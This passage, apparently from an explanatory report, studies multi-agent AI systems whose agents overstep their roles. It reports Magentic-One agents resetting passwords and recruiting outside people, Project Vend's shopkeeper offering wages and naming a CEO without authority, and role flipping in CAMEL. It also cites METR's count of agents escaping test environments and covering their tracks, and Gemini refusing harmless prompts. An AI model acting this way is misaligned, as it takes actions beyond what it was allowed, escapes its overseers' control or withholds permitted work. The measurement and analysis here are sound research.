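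A study with human viewers supports the general result but shows a weakness in the checking. Viewers of the Claude Opus 4.1 version scored 80.3 on the quiz and viewers of professionally made videos scored 78.8, but the difference means little with eight people in each group. People rated the layout of the Claude version 60.2 out of 100, while the automatic judge gave it 90.6. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also served as the critic, so it would probably miss the same overlapping labels in both roles.

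Google's video generator Veo 3 scored only 2.5 on the automatic quiz. The score isn't a fair measure of the generator, because its clips in the study with people lasted eight seconds, too short to teach much. But its text was also often blurred or corrupted, whereas code draws text and formulas exactly. A builder with both tools might reasonably tell the planner to use code for a diagram and the generator for a storm, much as in the first of the three lighthouse designs.

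### Rewriting the user's prompt

The best-documented failures come from products in which a language model rewrote the user's words before passing them to an image generator. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to expand vague requests, because detailed prompts give better pictures. It also tuned GPT-4 to follow several policies, such as removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in general terms. Images from an early trial had mostly shown people who were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to specify more varied people.

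Some of these changes went directly against the request. GPT-4 changed a prompt for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby into one for a professional basketball player. The user might well object, but GPT-4 did not exceed its role, because OpenAI had assigned it to make that change.

Other changes were mistakes. OpenAI reports that the early system sometimes added people to scenes that didn't need them, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. In one example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of a palace of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings. Even adding the single word "Japanese" to a prompt about an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man.

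In the potato kingdom example, GPT-4 did its own job poorly but did not exceed its role. It was the only component responsible for describing people in the prompt. OpenAI wanted these descriptions added only where a prompt called for them, but GPT-4 added them where the prompt did not.

OpenAI's choice of design may also have contributed. It scored several versions of the rewriting on how well they matched its intended behaviour. The version it released scored 64.0, while versions in which a second language model revised the prompt again scored 75.3 and 77.1. OpenAI chose the simpler version after weighing speed, performance and user experience. The scores combine several tasks, so they don't show whether a second revision would have kept people out of the potato kingdom.

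OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* explains that GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt developers sent to DALL·E 3 from their own software, and that they could not switch this off. In one example, GPT-4 turned a request for an endless grid of cubes into a paragraph that also specified the viewing angle and how light fell on the cubes. Developers' only control was to include instructions to GPT-4 in the prompt, which it might not follow. OpenAI's recommended wording, quoted in the developer forum post *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, asks the model to add no detail and use the prompt as it is.

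In another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer asked for a switch to turn the rewriting off. The developer had not agreed to the rewriting, but OpenAI had given GPT-4 permission to do it, so the dispute was over who should have been able to set GPT-4's role.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same arrangement on Azure, the company's cloud service. Azure rewrote all DALL·E 3 prompts by default, and could rewrite the same prompt differently from one request to the next. The response included the rewritten prompt, so developers could see what had changed, but only after the image had been generated.

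Rewriting may also have made the pictures worse on average. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes an experiment at UC Berkeley with 1,891 participants. DALL·E 3 produced better images than DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced that advantage by nearly 58%. OpenAI had found that detailed prompts give much better results. Both findings can be true if added detail helps only when the user wants it.

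DALL·E 3 is no longer in service. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page lists it as removed from the company's API, and a later edition of Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives 4 March 2026 as its retirement date on Azure. That edition also covers any Azure image request whose response can include a revised prompt, so prompt revision is not specific to DALL·E 3.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's explanation. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly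 wrong, such as those for a particular kind of person or historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan's explanation doesn't show that prompt rewriting caused this, although it resembles the over-detailed prompts of DALL·E 3. He names Imagen 2 as the image model behind the feature and says Google tuned the feature, but he doesn't mention a language model rewriting prompts. The tuning could have affected the prompts, the image model or both.

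By Google's account, the company tuned the system to produce a range of people but failed to specify the exceptions. On that account, the system didn't overstep its role, even if Google had always wanted those exceptions. If a role included everything its builder meant but never specified, any badly written instruction could lead to a case of overstepping, which would hide the builder's own mistakes. The refusals weren't overstepping either, because they were omissions.

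Google's response fits this reading. In a note to staff, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that "we got it wrong" and promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2024).

### Has a language model taken over from a video model?

There is no known documented incident of a language model writing code for a video model without being assigned to, as in the running example. The rewriting cases are the closest, but in those the language model was doing work its builder had assigned.

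The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that agents in these four systems stay within their roles. The experiments scored finished videos with benchmarks, quizzes and ratings, or counted rounds of review. None counted how often an agent acted outside its role. If an OmniAgent agent had done another agent's work and the film had turned out well, the ratings would have gone up.

The designs also leave little opportunity for this particular takeover. GenMAC's agents return boxes, prompts and settings, and the OmniAgent tools that Wei and colleagues name are models that generate or analyse media. Kubrick and Code2Video let agents write programs, but they have no video generator whose work an agent could take over. The lighthouse planner has both a generator and a tool for running code, which together would make the takeover possible.

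It is at least plausible that a language model directing a video generator would make some of the footage itself. Code2Video shows that language models can make usable video from code, and the ChatDev reviewer shows that a language model will sometimes do another agent's job. To test this directly, researchers could give a planner both a coding tool and a video generator, instruct it to get all footage from the generator, and include some shots that the generator can't produce. They would then check each trajectory to see where every clip came from.

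## Which cases have been documented outside role benchmarks?

Nobody has yet published that test of a planner with a video generator, but developers of other systems have described agents that left their roles, usually in passing, in a list of problems or a page of advice for users. Unlike the benchmarks that measure overstepping, these accounts can't show how common a behaviour is, only that it happens and sometimes what resulted.

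### Role flipping in CAMEL

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, put two language-model agents in a conversation and left them to finish a task together. A person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer. The trader is the "user" agent, which plans the work, gives one instruction at a time and decides when the task is finished. The programmer is the "assistant" agent, which answers each instruction with a solution. The trader tells the programmer to install Python libraries, then import them, then set up access to Twitter.

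In some conversations, the assistant suddenly started giving instructions and the user agent followed them, which Li and colleagues call role flipping. The assistant's role is to answer, so giving instructions is unassigned direction. It is also a takeover, because choosing the next step is the user agent's job. If the user agent starts producing solutions, it oversteps too, though only because the assistant told it to.

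Li and colleagues tried to prevent flips by including the sentence "Never flip roles!" in both agents' prompts and having the surrounding program end the conversation if the assistant gives an instruction. They also advised against letting the assistant ask questions because this can contribute to a flip, but ChatDev's builders later encouraged such questions.

Li and colleagues still list role flipping among the four main problems in the conversations they generated, so their prompts probably didn't eliminate it. They tried several prompt designs, but in that list they don't say which ones led to flips or how many flips they found, although one of their datasets alone has 25,000 conversations. The program stops a conversation when the assistant first gives an instruction, so it's unknown whether a flipped pair would have finished the task. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the case is now mostly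 of historical interest.

*Under the Surface* (2024), a study of data generated by language models, later searched conversations of this kind for flips. CAMEL's prompts tell the user agent to label its messages "Instruction:" and the assistant to label its own "Solution:". The study counts a flip when an agent uses only the other agent's label. A message with both labels counts as normal, and a message with neither counts as an interruption. This method is easy to automate, but it checks only the labels, so it would miss an assistant that gives an order under its own label, such as "Solution: first send me your list of stocks".

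### Unrequested actions in Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (2024) describes a Microsoft system for open-ended tasks that involve websites and files. An orchestrator writes a plan and chooses which of four other agents acts next. One operates a web browser, one opens files in a read-only viewer, one writes code, and one, which is ordinary software with no language model, runs it. The builders divided the work by tool rather than by job title because different jobs can require the same tools. A researcher and a data analyst may both need a browser.

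During development, a configuration error prevented the agents from logging in to one of the simulated websites in the WebArena benchmark. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the password. WebArena also includes a simulated discussion forum that its tasks call Reddit. Agents noticed that the forum wasn't Reddit and sent other agents to the real site. In a handful of cases, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request.

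Most of these were attempted permission breaches. The agents had instructions to log in to the test site, but not to reset the account's password. Emailing a textbook author falls outside every role on the team, so Yang and colleagues' definition would not cover it. The Reddit case is less clear, because telling other agents where to work is part of the orchestrator's role and the task did name Reddit. The agents may have taken the instructions more literally than the builders intended.

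Network restrictions blocked access to the real Reddit. The attempts to recruit people failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. The builders also changed the prompts to discourage such attempts. Agents did accept cookie notices and websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone, though accepting terms arguably required the user's consent.

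The builders saw another kind of improvisation when they removed agents to measure each one's contribution. In one run without the two coding agents, the remaining agents had a task that was expected to require running a program. The file agent solved it by reading the code and predicting the program's output. In a run without the file agent, the other agents looked for a PDF viewer on the web.

Both of these cases resemble what the lighthouse planner does when the generator fails, in that an agent finds another way to finish with the tools it has. Neither was a takeover, because no agent held the missing role. The substitutes were usually worse than the original. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools, removing any one of the four agents cut performance by 21% to 39%.

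*Magentic-One* doesn't identify which agent tried to reset the password or how many runs the "handful" of recruitment attempts came from. It also can't show that dividing the work contributed to these actions, because a single agent with the same tools might have done the same when it couldn't log in. The system ran mainly on GPT-4o, and newer models may take such actions more often or less often.

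### A shopkeeper and its manager in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's offices that language models ran for real customers. In the experiment's second phase, the shop had three agents. Claudius, the shopkeeper, found products, set prices and dealt with customers. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set sales targets, and its rules required Claudius to get Cash's approval for all financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other custom goods. Claudius and Cash used the same underlying model.

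Claudius twice made or began to make a decision that belonged to someone else. In the first case, a staff member reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked the staff member to become the shop's security officer and started negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour. When a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it dropped the idea and added that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

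The second case happened while staff were voting on a name for the CEO agent. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, then proposed adding the colleague's own name to it. Claudius announced that the colleague had been elected the actual CEO of the business. The people running the experiment had to take back control and give it to Cash.

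In both cases, Claudius made a decision that belonged to someone else. It offered a wage without the approval that Cash's rule required, and mentioned the requirement only after a person objected. The second decision was who would be CEO, which was up to the people running the experiment, who had already picked Cash. Claudius seems to have misunderstood the task in that case, since Anthropic thinks it confused choosing a name for the CEO with choosing the CEO.

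Cash's failures were mostly poor work within its role. Its job included ruling on requests for lenient treatment of customers, and it approved about eight times as many as it refused. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled. Cash also exchanged messages with Claudius through the night about "eternal transcendence".

Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Cash apologised for its "initial overreach", but its mistake was about the law. Nobody suggested that it lacked the authority to decide on the shop's contracts.

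Anthropic concludes that Cash didn't help much and may have made things worse, in part because it shared Claudius's blind spots. Clothius was more successful, partly, the company says, because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. That is plausible, but Clothius also had its own design tools and sold products that people wanted. The experiment can't separate these causes because newer models, better tools and new instructions were introduced during the same period.

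Many of the customers were trying to trick the agents. A staff member led Claudius into announcing the wrong CEO, so that case is weak evidence of how it would behave with honest customers. The job offer is better evidence of overstepping because Claudius came up with it on its own. However, both are single incidents, picked from several months of trading for a public account of the experiment.

### A lead agent that does its teammates' work

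Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature that runs several sessions as a team. The manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes two roles. The lead starts the other sessions, divides the work into tasks and combines the results. The other sessions, called teammates, carry out the tasks. The lead can assign a task to a teammate, or a teammate can claim the next free task from a shared list.

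Sometimes the lead starts implementing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. This is a takeover if a teammate already has the task. If nobody has claimed the task, it's less clear that this is a takeover, because the manual describes the lead as a coordinator but doesn't forbid it to write code. The lighthouse planner's role was unclear in the same way in the design where the builder never said who could make the footage. The lead's case is the closest documented one to the running example, since the lead, like the planner, assigns work it could do itself.

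Anthropic's manual doesn't describe any damage from this problem. Its remedy is for users who notice the problem to tell the lead to wait until its teammates have finished. Only a prompt then enforces the lead's role, although users can restrict a teammate's tools in software by basing that teammate on a saved role definition. The blogger theneildave, in *5 claude code features*, also recommends a "delegate mode" that limits the lead to coordination tools, but the manual doesn't mention this mode.

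A lead that takes over a task could easily destroy a teammate's work. Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file overwrite each other's changes, and the same would presumably happen between a lead and a teammate. The software stops two teammates from claiming the same task at once, but it doesn't stop them from editing the same file.

The manual gives no frequency beyond the word "sometimes". It doesn't identify which model behaves this way or include a trajectory, so nobody can check whether the lead took over tasks that teammates had claimed, or whether its work was any worse. The manual is still fairly good evidence that the behaviour occurs, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product and probably wouldn't include the advice if users never needed it.

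### Companies that report agents acting out of scope

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describe how OpenAI agents gave one another work outside their assignment during a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. However, the agents were not specialised models.

A much broader claim comes from a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm. Mascellino (2026) reports the main result in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating AI agents.

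The survey doesn't describe the agents' roles and isn't limited to multi-agent systems. The 65% covers any agent that acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including one that worked alone. Some of these incidents would be permission breaches, but acting outside "intended scope" could also include takeovers or work that belonged to no role.

According to TechInformed, the 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on their organisation and 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught in time. Measurable effects could include exposed data, financial harm or reputational harm, but the report doesn't break them down by type or severity. A little over a third of respondents knew of no such incident.

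EMA prepared the report for Cequence, a security company that sells products for controlling AI agents and so benefits if companies worry about agents. That doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to check what the 65% figure measures. It is a share of organisations, not of agents or tasks, so a company where one agent once opened the wrong folder adds as much to it as a company where agents exceed their permissions every day. Even if EMA had chosen the respondents at random, a sample of 202 would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

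The figure could also be too low. Of the respondents, 47% had no automated central list of the agents in their organisation, and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. Some of those who knew of no incident may have had no way to notice one. Broad permissions make incidents more likely to go unnoticed, because an agent with broad access can leave its assigned task without triggering an access error. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave new agents broad standing access that they reviewed only periodically.

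In another survey, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% of organisations said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions, while 53% said it happens occasionally or sometimes. By contrast, a third of EMA's respondents knew of no incident. The difference may come from the samples or from how the questions were worded. Either way, the 65% isn't a stable estimate of how many companies have the problem, and neither survey shows how often one specialised model does another's job.

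### What the cases share and what goes unreported

CAMEL's assistant began directing the work it was supposed to do, while Claude Code's lead began doing the work it was supposed to direct. In Project Vend, a language model crossed the line between proposing a decision and making it. All three could overstep just by producing text or using tools they already had. Some of Magentic-One's agents also tried to overstep, but failed because they lacked the account or network connection they needed.

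The comparison is weak evidence for restricting access, though, because the builders didn't choose these examples to test whether restrictions help. The Magentic-One examples come from a discussion of risks, where an agent that tries to contact a government is a more useful example than one that quietly edits the wrong file. Anthropic says many other stories arose in its shop and tells a few of the most entertaining.

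Collections of serious incidents are even more selective. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The report documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or covering their tracks. A lead agent that finishes a teammate's task early would probably not be included, however often it did so.

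METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Logging would make the record less dependent on which incidents people choose to report, but a company can log only what it notices. If a reviewer rewrites a program and it works, the user has no reason to complain and the builder has no reason to check the log. Researchers have to read the trajectories of successful runs as well as failed ones to find takeovers like these.

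## How often do agents overstep, and how is it measured?

Two studies, by Zhou et al. and Yang et al., counted oversteps across many runs of ChatDev, including runs that produced a working program. Both used the model Qwen2.5-7B and tasks from SRDD, a set of 1,200 short software descriptions published by ChatDev's builders. Zhou et al. found overstepping in 81.3% of tasks, and Yang et al. found it in 42.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as an overstep.

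### Counting tasks and counting trajectories

Both groups report the share of tasks with at least one overstep:

$$\text{overstepping rate} = \frac{\text{tasks with at least one overstep}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

A task with one overstep counts as much towards the overstep rate as a task with many. The rate depends on how many messages the agents send, because each message is another chance to overstep. Zhou and colleagues looked at up to ten turns of conversation per task.

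Yang and colleagues also counted the trajectories that contained an overstep. ChatDev with Qwen had 987. Oversteps occurred in 42.67% of its 1,200 tasks, or 512 tasks, so each affected task had almost two such trajectories on average. MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B overstepped in 25.33% of tasks and had 423 such trajectories, or about 1.4 per affected task.

The count shows whether agents overstep repeatedly within a task, which the rate can't show. But the count is a total, so running twice as many tasks would roughly double it.

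### The role clarity score

Zhou and colleagues also propose a role clarity score, which software can calculate without anyone judging the messages. It measures how closely each agent's messages match its own role description, compared with the other agents' descriptions.

The method turns everything agent $i$ wrote during a task into a vector $\mathbf{b}_i$, and turns the description of role $j$ into a vector $\mathbf{r}_j$. To get these vectors, a language model reads the text and the method averages the model's internal numbers over the whole of it. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

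$$s_{ij} = \cos(\mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{r}_j).$$

These similarities form a table with one row per agent and one column per role description. A function called softmax then converts each row into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature turns a small difference in similarity into a large difference in shares.

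If every agent matched only its own description, the table of shares $P$ would be the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues subtract $I$ from $P$ and measure the size of what remains with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$M = P - I, \qquad \lVert M \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert M \rVert_F}.$$

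The score $C$ is 1 when the roles are perfectly clear and falls as the agents' messages move towards other roles.

Take a chief executive and a chief product officer as an example. The executive's messages have a similarity of 0.80 with the executive's description and 0.60 with the officer's. The officer's messages have a similarity of 0.70 with the executive's description and 0.75 with the officer's own. With a temperature of 0.1,

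$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.60 \\ 0.70 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.881 & 0.119 \\ 0.378 & 0.622 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.119 & 0.119 \\ 0.378 & -0.378 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm of $M$ is about 0.56, so $C$ is about 0.64. Most of the loss comes from the officer, whose messages match the two descriptions almost equally well.

With a temperature of 1, the shares are much closer together, at 0.55 and 0.45 for the executive and 0.49 and 0.51 for the officer. The norm rises to about 0.94 and $C$ falls to about 0.52, although the agents' messages are unchanged.

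Zhou and colleagues don't report the temperature they used. It must have been below 1, because their agents scored 0.91 after fine-tuning, and at a temperature of 1 two agents can't score above 0.81, however far apart the similarities are. Their scores can be compared with another study's only if both used the same temperature.

If each agent's messages match both role descriptions equally well, every share is 0.5 and every entry of $M$ is 0.5 or −0.5. The norm is then 1 and $C$ is exactly 0.5, whatever the temperature. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested before fine-tuning came close to this. On SWE-Dev, a set of tasks that involve adding features to existing software, they scored 0.5007 with Llama and 0.5328 with Qwen.

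For $n$ agents with indistinguishable roles, the formula gives $1/(1+\sqrt{n-1})$, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.33 for a team of five. A score of 0.5 would therefore be a poor result for two agents but a somewhat better one for five.

A clarity score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the agents did each other's work, because the two role descriptions may use similar language. The clarity score and the overstepping rate also rank the models differently. On SRDD, Llama overstepped less often than Qwen (62.3% of tasks against 81.3%) but had the lower clarity score (0.5003 against 0.5278). The same reversal occurred on SWE-Dev. In one fine-tuning experiment, Llama's overstepping rate fell from 43.4% to zero, while its clarity score rose only from 0.5007 to 0.5296.

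One likely reason is that the method averages over everything an agent wrote. A reviewer that writes ten paragraphs of comments and then one function would still resemble a reviewer on average, even though the function is an overstep.

Yang and colleagues use the name "role clarity score" for a simpler calculation, the cosine similarity between an agent's trajectory and its own role instruction, ignoring the other roles. In the example above, this would give an average of 0.775. If all four similarities rose by 0.1, this score would rise to 0.875, but Zhou and colleagues' score would not change because it depends only on the differences within a row. Yang and colleagues' 0.621 for ChatDev with Qwen is therefore not comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 0.5278.

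### Why the two ChatDev rates differ

An agent in ChatDev ends a discussion by writing its decision with the marker `<INFO>`. Zhou and colleagues treat this marker as the sign that no agent overstepped. It is easy to check but indirect. Two agents could keep to their roles and still use up their ten turns without reaching a decision, and an agent could overstep early and write the marker later.

The rate also depends heavily on how strictly one reads the marker. On SWE-Dev, Qwen's rate was 46.4% when Zhou and colleagues required the correct format and 67.0% when they also accepted badly formatted markers. If the marker means that nobody overstepped, accepting more markers should have lowered the rate. The paper doesn't explain the increase, so it isn't clear what either figure counts.

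Yang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had overstepped. They instructed it to ignore formatting, so a missing bracket made no difference. The rule that suggestions don't count as overstepping would tend to lower the measured rate.

The choice of roles doesn't explain the gap. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the chief executive and the chief product officer, who discuss the requirements at the start. Yang and colleagues also included the code reviewer, which can only have raised their rate.

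The two groups probably also used different settings or a different selection of tasks. With an unmodified ChatDev, 97.1% of the programs ran in one study and 87.1% in the other, although both papers define this measure in nearly the same way. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap of nearly 39 percentage points comes from the marker.

Of the two figures, 42.7% is the better estimate of takeovers, because Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements by hand. They labelled 100 trajectories without seeing its answers, and agreed with it on 100% of the chief executive's trajectories, 98% of the chief product officer's and 96% of the reviewer's. Because the researchers did the labelling themselves, using the same criteria as GPT-4o, the test shows only that GPT-4o applied their definition as they intended. Other people might count different behaviour as a takeover.

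Minor breaches are harder to agree on. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests how well models keep to a role when users behave in different ways, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. For an agent that operates a website, GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 95.3% of the time on clear breaches but only 78.7% of the time on whether there was any deviation at all.

Software checks are not always a good substitute for a judge. *RoleFUZZER* also compared the judge's verdicts with the saved state of the website. Agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Most of the breaches were steps the agent had skipped, and the saved state couldn't settle those cases.

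### Why other studies report only a few per cent

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of only 1.5% for agents that "disobey role specification", one of 14 kinds of failure in its taxonomy, MAST. To develop the taxonomy, six experts read the records of 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. OpenAI's o1 language model then used it to label failures in 1,642 runs from seven systems, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One.

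The category is broader than Yang and colleagues' definition because it covers any failure to keep to a role's responsibilities or constraints. For example, a chief product officer agent in ChatDev might end a discussion before the chief executive agent has agreed. It breaches its role by writing the marker that ends the discussion, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat that marker as a sign of good behaviour.

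The 1.5% looks low mainly because it is a share of all the failures that o1 labelled, not a share of runs. The percentages for the 14 kinds of failure add up to 100, even though one run can contain several kinds. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, which applies MAST to newer models on IT tasks, reports an average of 2.6 kinds of failure per run with Gemini-3-Flash.

Cemri and colleagues also give separate counts for open models, which show how much the measured rate of role failure depends on the denominator. Out of 100 ChatDev runs with CodeLlama-7B, 45 contained a role failure. The same runs contained 801 failure labels in total, because the model also repeated steps, lost track of the conversation and failed in many other ways. Role failures therefore occurred in 45% of the runs but made up only 5.6% of the labels.

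The labelling method may also have reduced the figure. In a comparison by Cemri and colleagues, o1 found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked. It had to look for 14 kinds of failure in the record of a whole run, while GPT-4o in the study by Yang and colleagues answered one question about one agent. A judge with the narrower task would probably notice more oversteps.

Reports from developers give another low figure. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 resolved issue reports from 21 open-source projects. They used a language model and then manual checks to narrow these to 944 reports about multi-agent problems, of which 36 (3.8%) were "role issues".

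Most of these 36 reports probably don't describe overstepping. In 30, the system failed to assign or evaluate roles correctly. In one of these, CAMEL's software stopped because it couldn't find a good enough match for a role. The other six concern wrong labels in logs, such as a user agent's message recorded as the assistant's. Rehman and colleagues put cases where an agent uses another agent's tools in a separate category for tool problems, although some of those cases would be permission breaches.

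Like the complaints on Reddit, these reports show what people complain about, so the 3.8% can't show how often agents leave their roles.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.3% | Zhou and colleagues | Tasks with an overstep by either of two agents, judged by the marker | ChatDev tasks |
| 42.7% | Yang and colleagues | Tasks with a trajectory that GPT-4o labelled as overstepping | ChatDev tasks |
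| 1.5% | Cemri and colleagues | Failures to keep to a role | All failure labels in the collection |
| 3.8% | Rehman and colleagues | Reports about role assignment or role labels | Reports about multi-agent problems |

### Which models and roles overstep most

Smaller models overstepped more often in the ChatDev experiments. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 35.8% with Qwen2.5-14B and 42.7% with the 7B model. They also report 55.9% for a "2.5B" model, but that size is probably a misprint because the Qwen2.5 family has no such model. Cemri and colleagues found role failures in only 4 of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, against 45 with CodeLlama-7B. Those two models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the main reason.

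A few roles account for most of the oversteps. Yang and colleagues ran both systems with Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks and measured each role separately.

| System | Roles that overstepped often | All other roles |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Chief executive 35.7%, chief product officer 31.9%, code reviewer 18.5% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| MetaGPT | Product manager 19.2%, project manager 15.7% | 0.6% to 2.1% |

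The agents that write the code, ChatDev's programmer and MetaGPT's engineer, almost never overstepped. This may partly reflect the definition of overstepping, since the obvious way to do too much in a software company is to write the program, which is already these two agents' job.

MetaGPT's agents seem to overstep less than ChatDev's. In the table above, where both systems used the same model on the same tasks, MetaGPT's worst role had about half the rate of ChatDev's worst. With CodeLlama-7B, Cemri and colleagues counted role failures in 12 of 100 MetaGPT runs and 45 of 100 ChatDev runs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the counts were 1 and 4. The overall rates of 25.3% and 42.7% don't establish a difference between the systems, because one comes from Llama and the other from Qwen. MetaGPT's fixed document formats could explain why its agents had fewer failures, but the two systems also differ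 in their roles, prompts and order of work.

The per-task rates come from small models in simulated software companies, so they are weak evidence about current large models or about a team that makes videos. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tests recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in roles such as judge and head of a parliamentary committee, but it examines how senior agents use material from their subordinates. For example, one prompt tells the chair of a scientific conference to overrule a recommendation that only counts the reviewers' votes. A chair that accepts such a recommendation has failed to do its own job but has not overstepped its role.

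### Lower scores and longer runs

Yang and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B, ChatDev tasks in which agents overstepped had quality scores 20.75% lower than tasks in which they didn't, and took 86.24% longer to finish. The quality score averages three measures: whether the code is free of unfinished placeholders, whether it runs, and how closely its text matches the request, as calculated by software. None of these measures tests whether the program does what the user wanted.

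The comparison doesn't establish that overstepping caused the differences, although Yang and colleagues present them as its impact. A difficult task could lead to a worse program, a longer run and more oversteps, even if the oversteps did no harm. Longer runs also contain more messages, which gives agents more chances to overstep.

Poor work can also come before the overstep. In ChatDev, the reviewer added code to the cultural-facts program after the programmer had left it unfinished. That would still count as a low-quality task with overstepping.

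Better evidence would come from running the same tasks with and without overstepping. Yang and colleagues came closer to this with a technique that adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. The technique reduced oversteps and improved quality and speed, but it probably did more than prevent oversteps. If all their figures come from the same runs, tasks without overstepping originally took about 250 seconds on average. With the technique, the average for all tasks was 211 seconds, so either the tasks that originally had no overstepping became faster, or the other tasks became faster than those had been.

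Cemri and colleagues changed the prompts in ChatDev so that only the more senior agent could end a discussion. The system then completed 11 of 32 programming tasks, up from 8. They credit the improvement to clearer roles, but they had also told the agents that check the program to pay more attention to unusual cases. The three additional completed tasks could be due to either change or to chance.

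## Why do models leave their roles, and can training keep them there?

Clearer prompts may have helped ChatDev a little, but the right remedy depends on why models leave their roles. Researchers have suggested that it happens because one general model is used for every role, because training rewards helpfulness, and because instructions have less effect in long conversations. An agent may also leave its role because it is stuck, or because its model is too small to follow the role well. Most of the evidence comes from single models, not teams. Two groups have also changed the models themselves, which greatly reduced overstepping but improved the resulting programs less.

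### One model in every role

Using one language model for every role makes overstepping possible but doesn't explain when it happens. When Yang and colleagues did this in ChatDev, the agent playing chief executive often overstepped, while the one playing chief technology officer almost never did. Both agents had the same abilities, so the difference must come from their instructions or the work they were given.

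When Yang and colleagues gave the model the same subtasks with and without its role instruction, the instruction shifted the model's internal state in a consistent direction. An agent that oversteps its role has therefore probably processed the instruction, at least before it starts writing.

### Training to be helpful

Training teaches language models to give people what they ask for, but many roles require an agent to hold back. The most detailed evidence on this conflict comes from *RoleFUZZER*, which puts a single model in a role and has it talk to a simulated user.

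The study covers five roles, each with four rules. GPT-5-mini invents an ordinary user whose goal conflicts with one of the rules, such as a student who wants the answer to a calculus problem minutes before a quiz is due. It then plays that user for up to eight turns. Separate calls to GPT-5-mini check that the user's messages are believable and score every reply against the rules. A planner uses a 64-cell grid, which pairs 16 kinds of user behaviour with the four rules, to find untried combinations. Three models each had 240 conversations in each role.

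The table gives the share of conversations with a clear breach of some of these rules.

| Role and rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: never give the full answer | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Job interviewer: keep to the structured assessment | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Tutor: keep student information confidential | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
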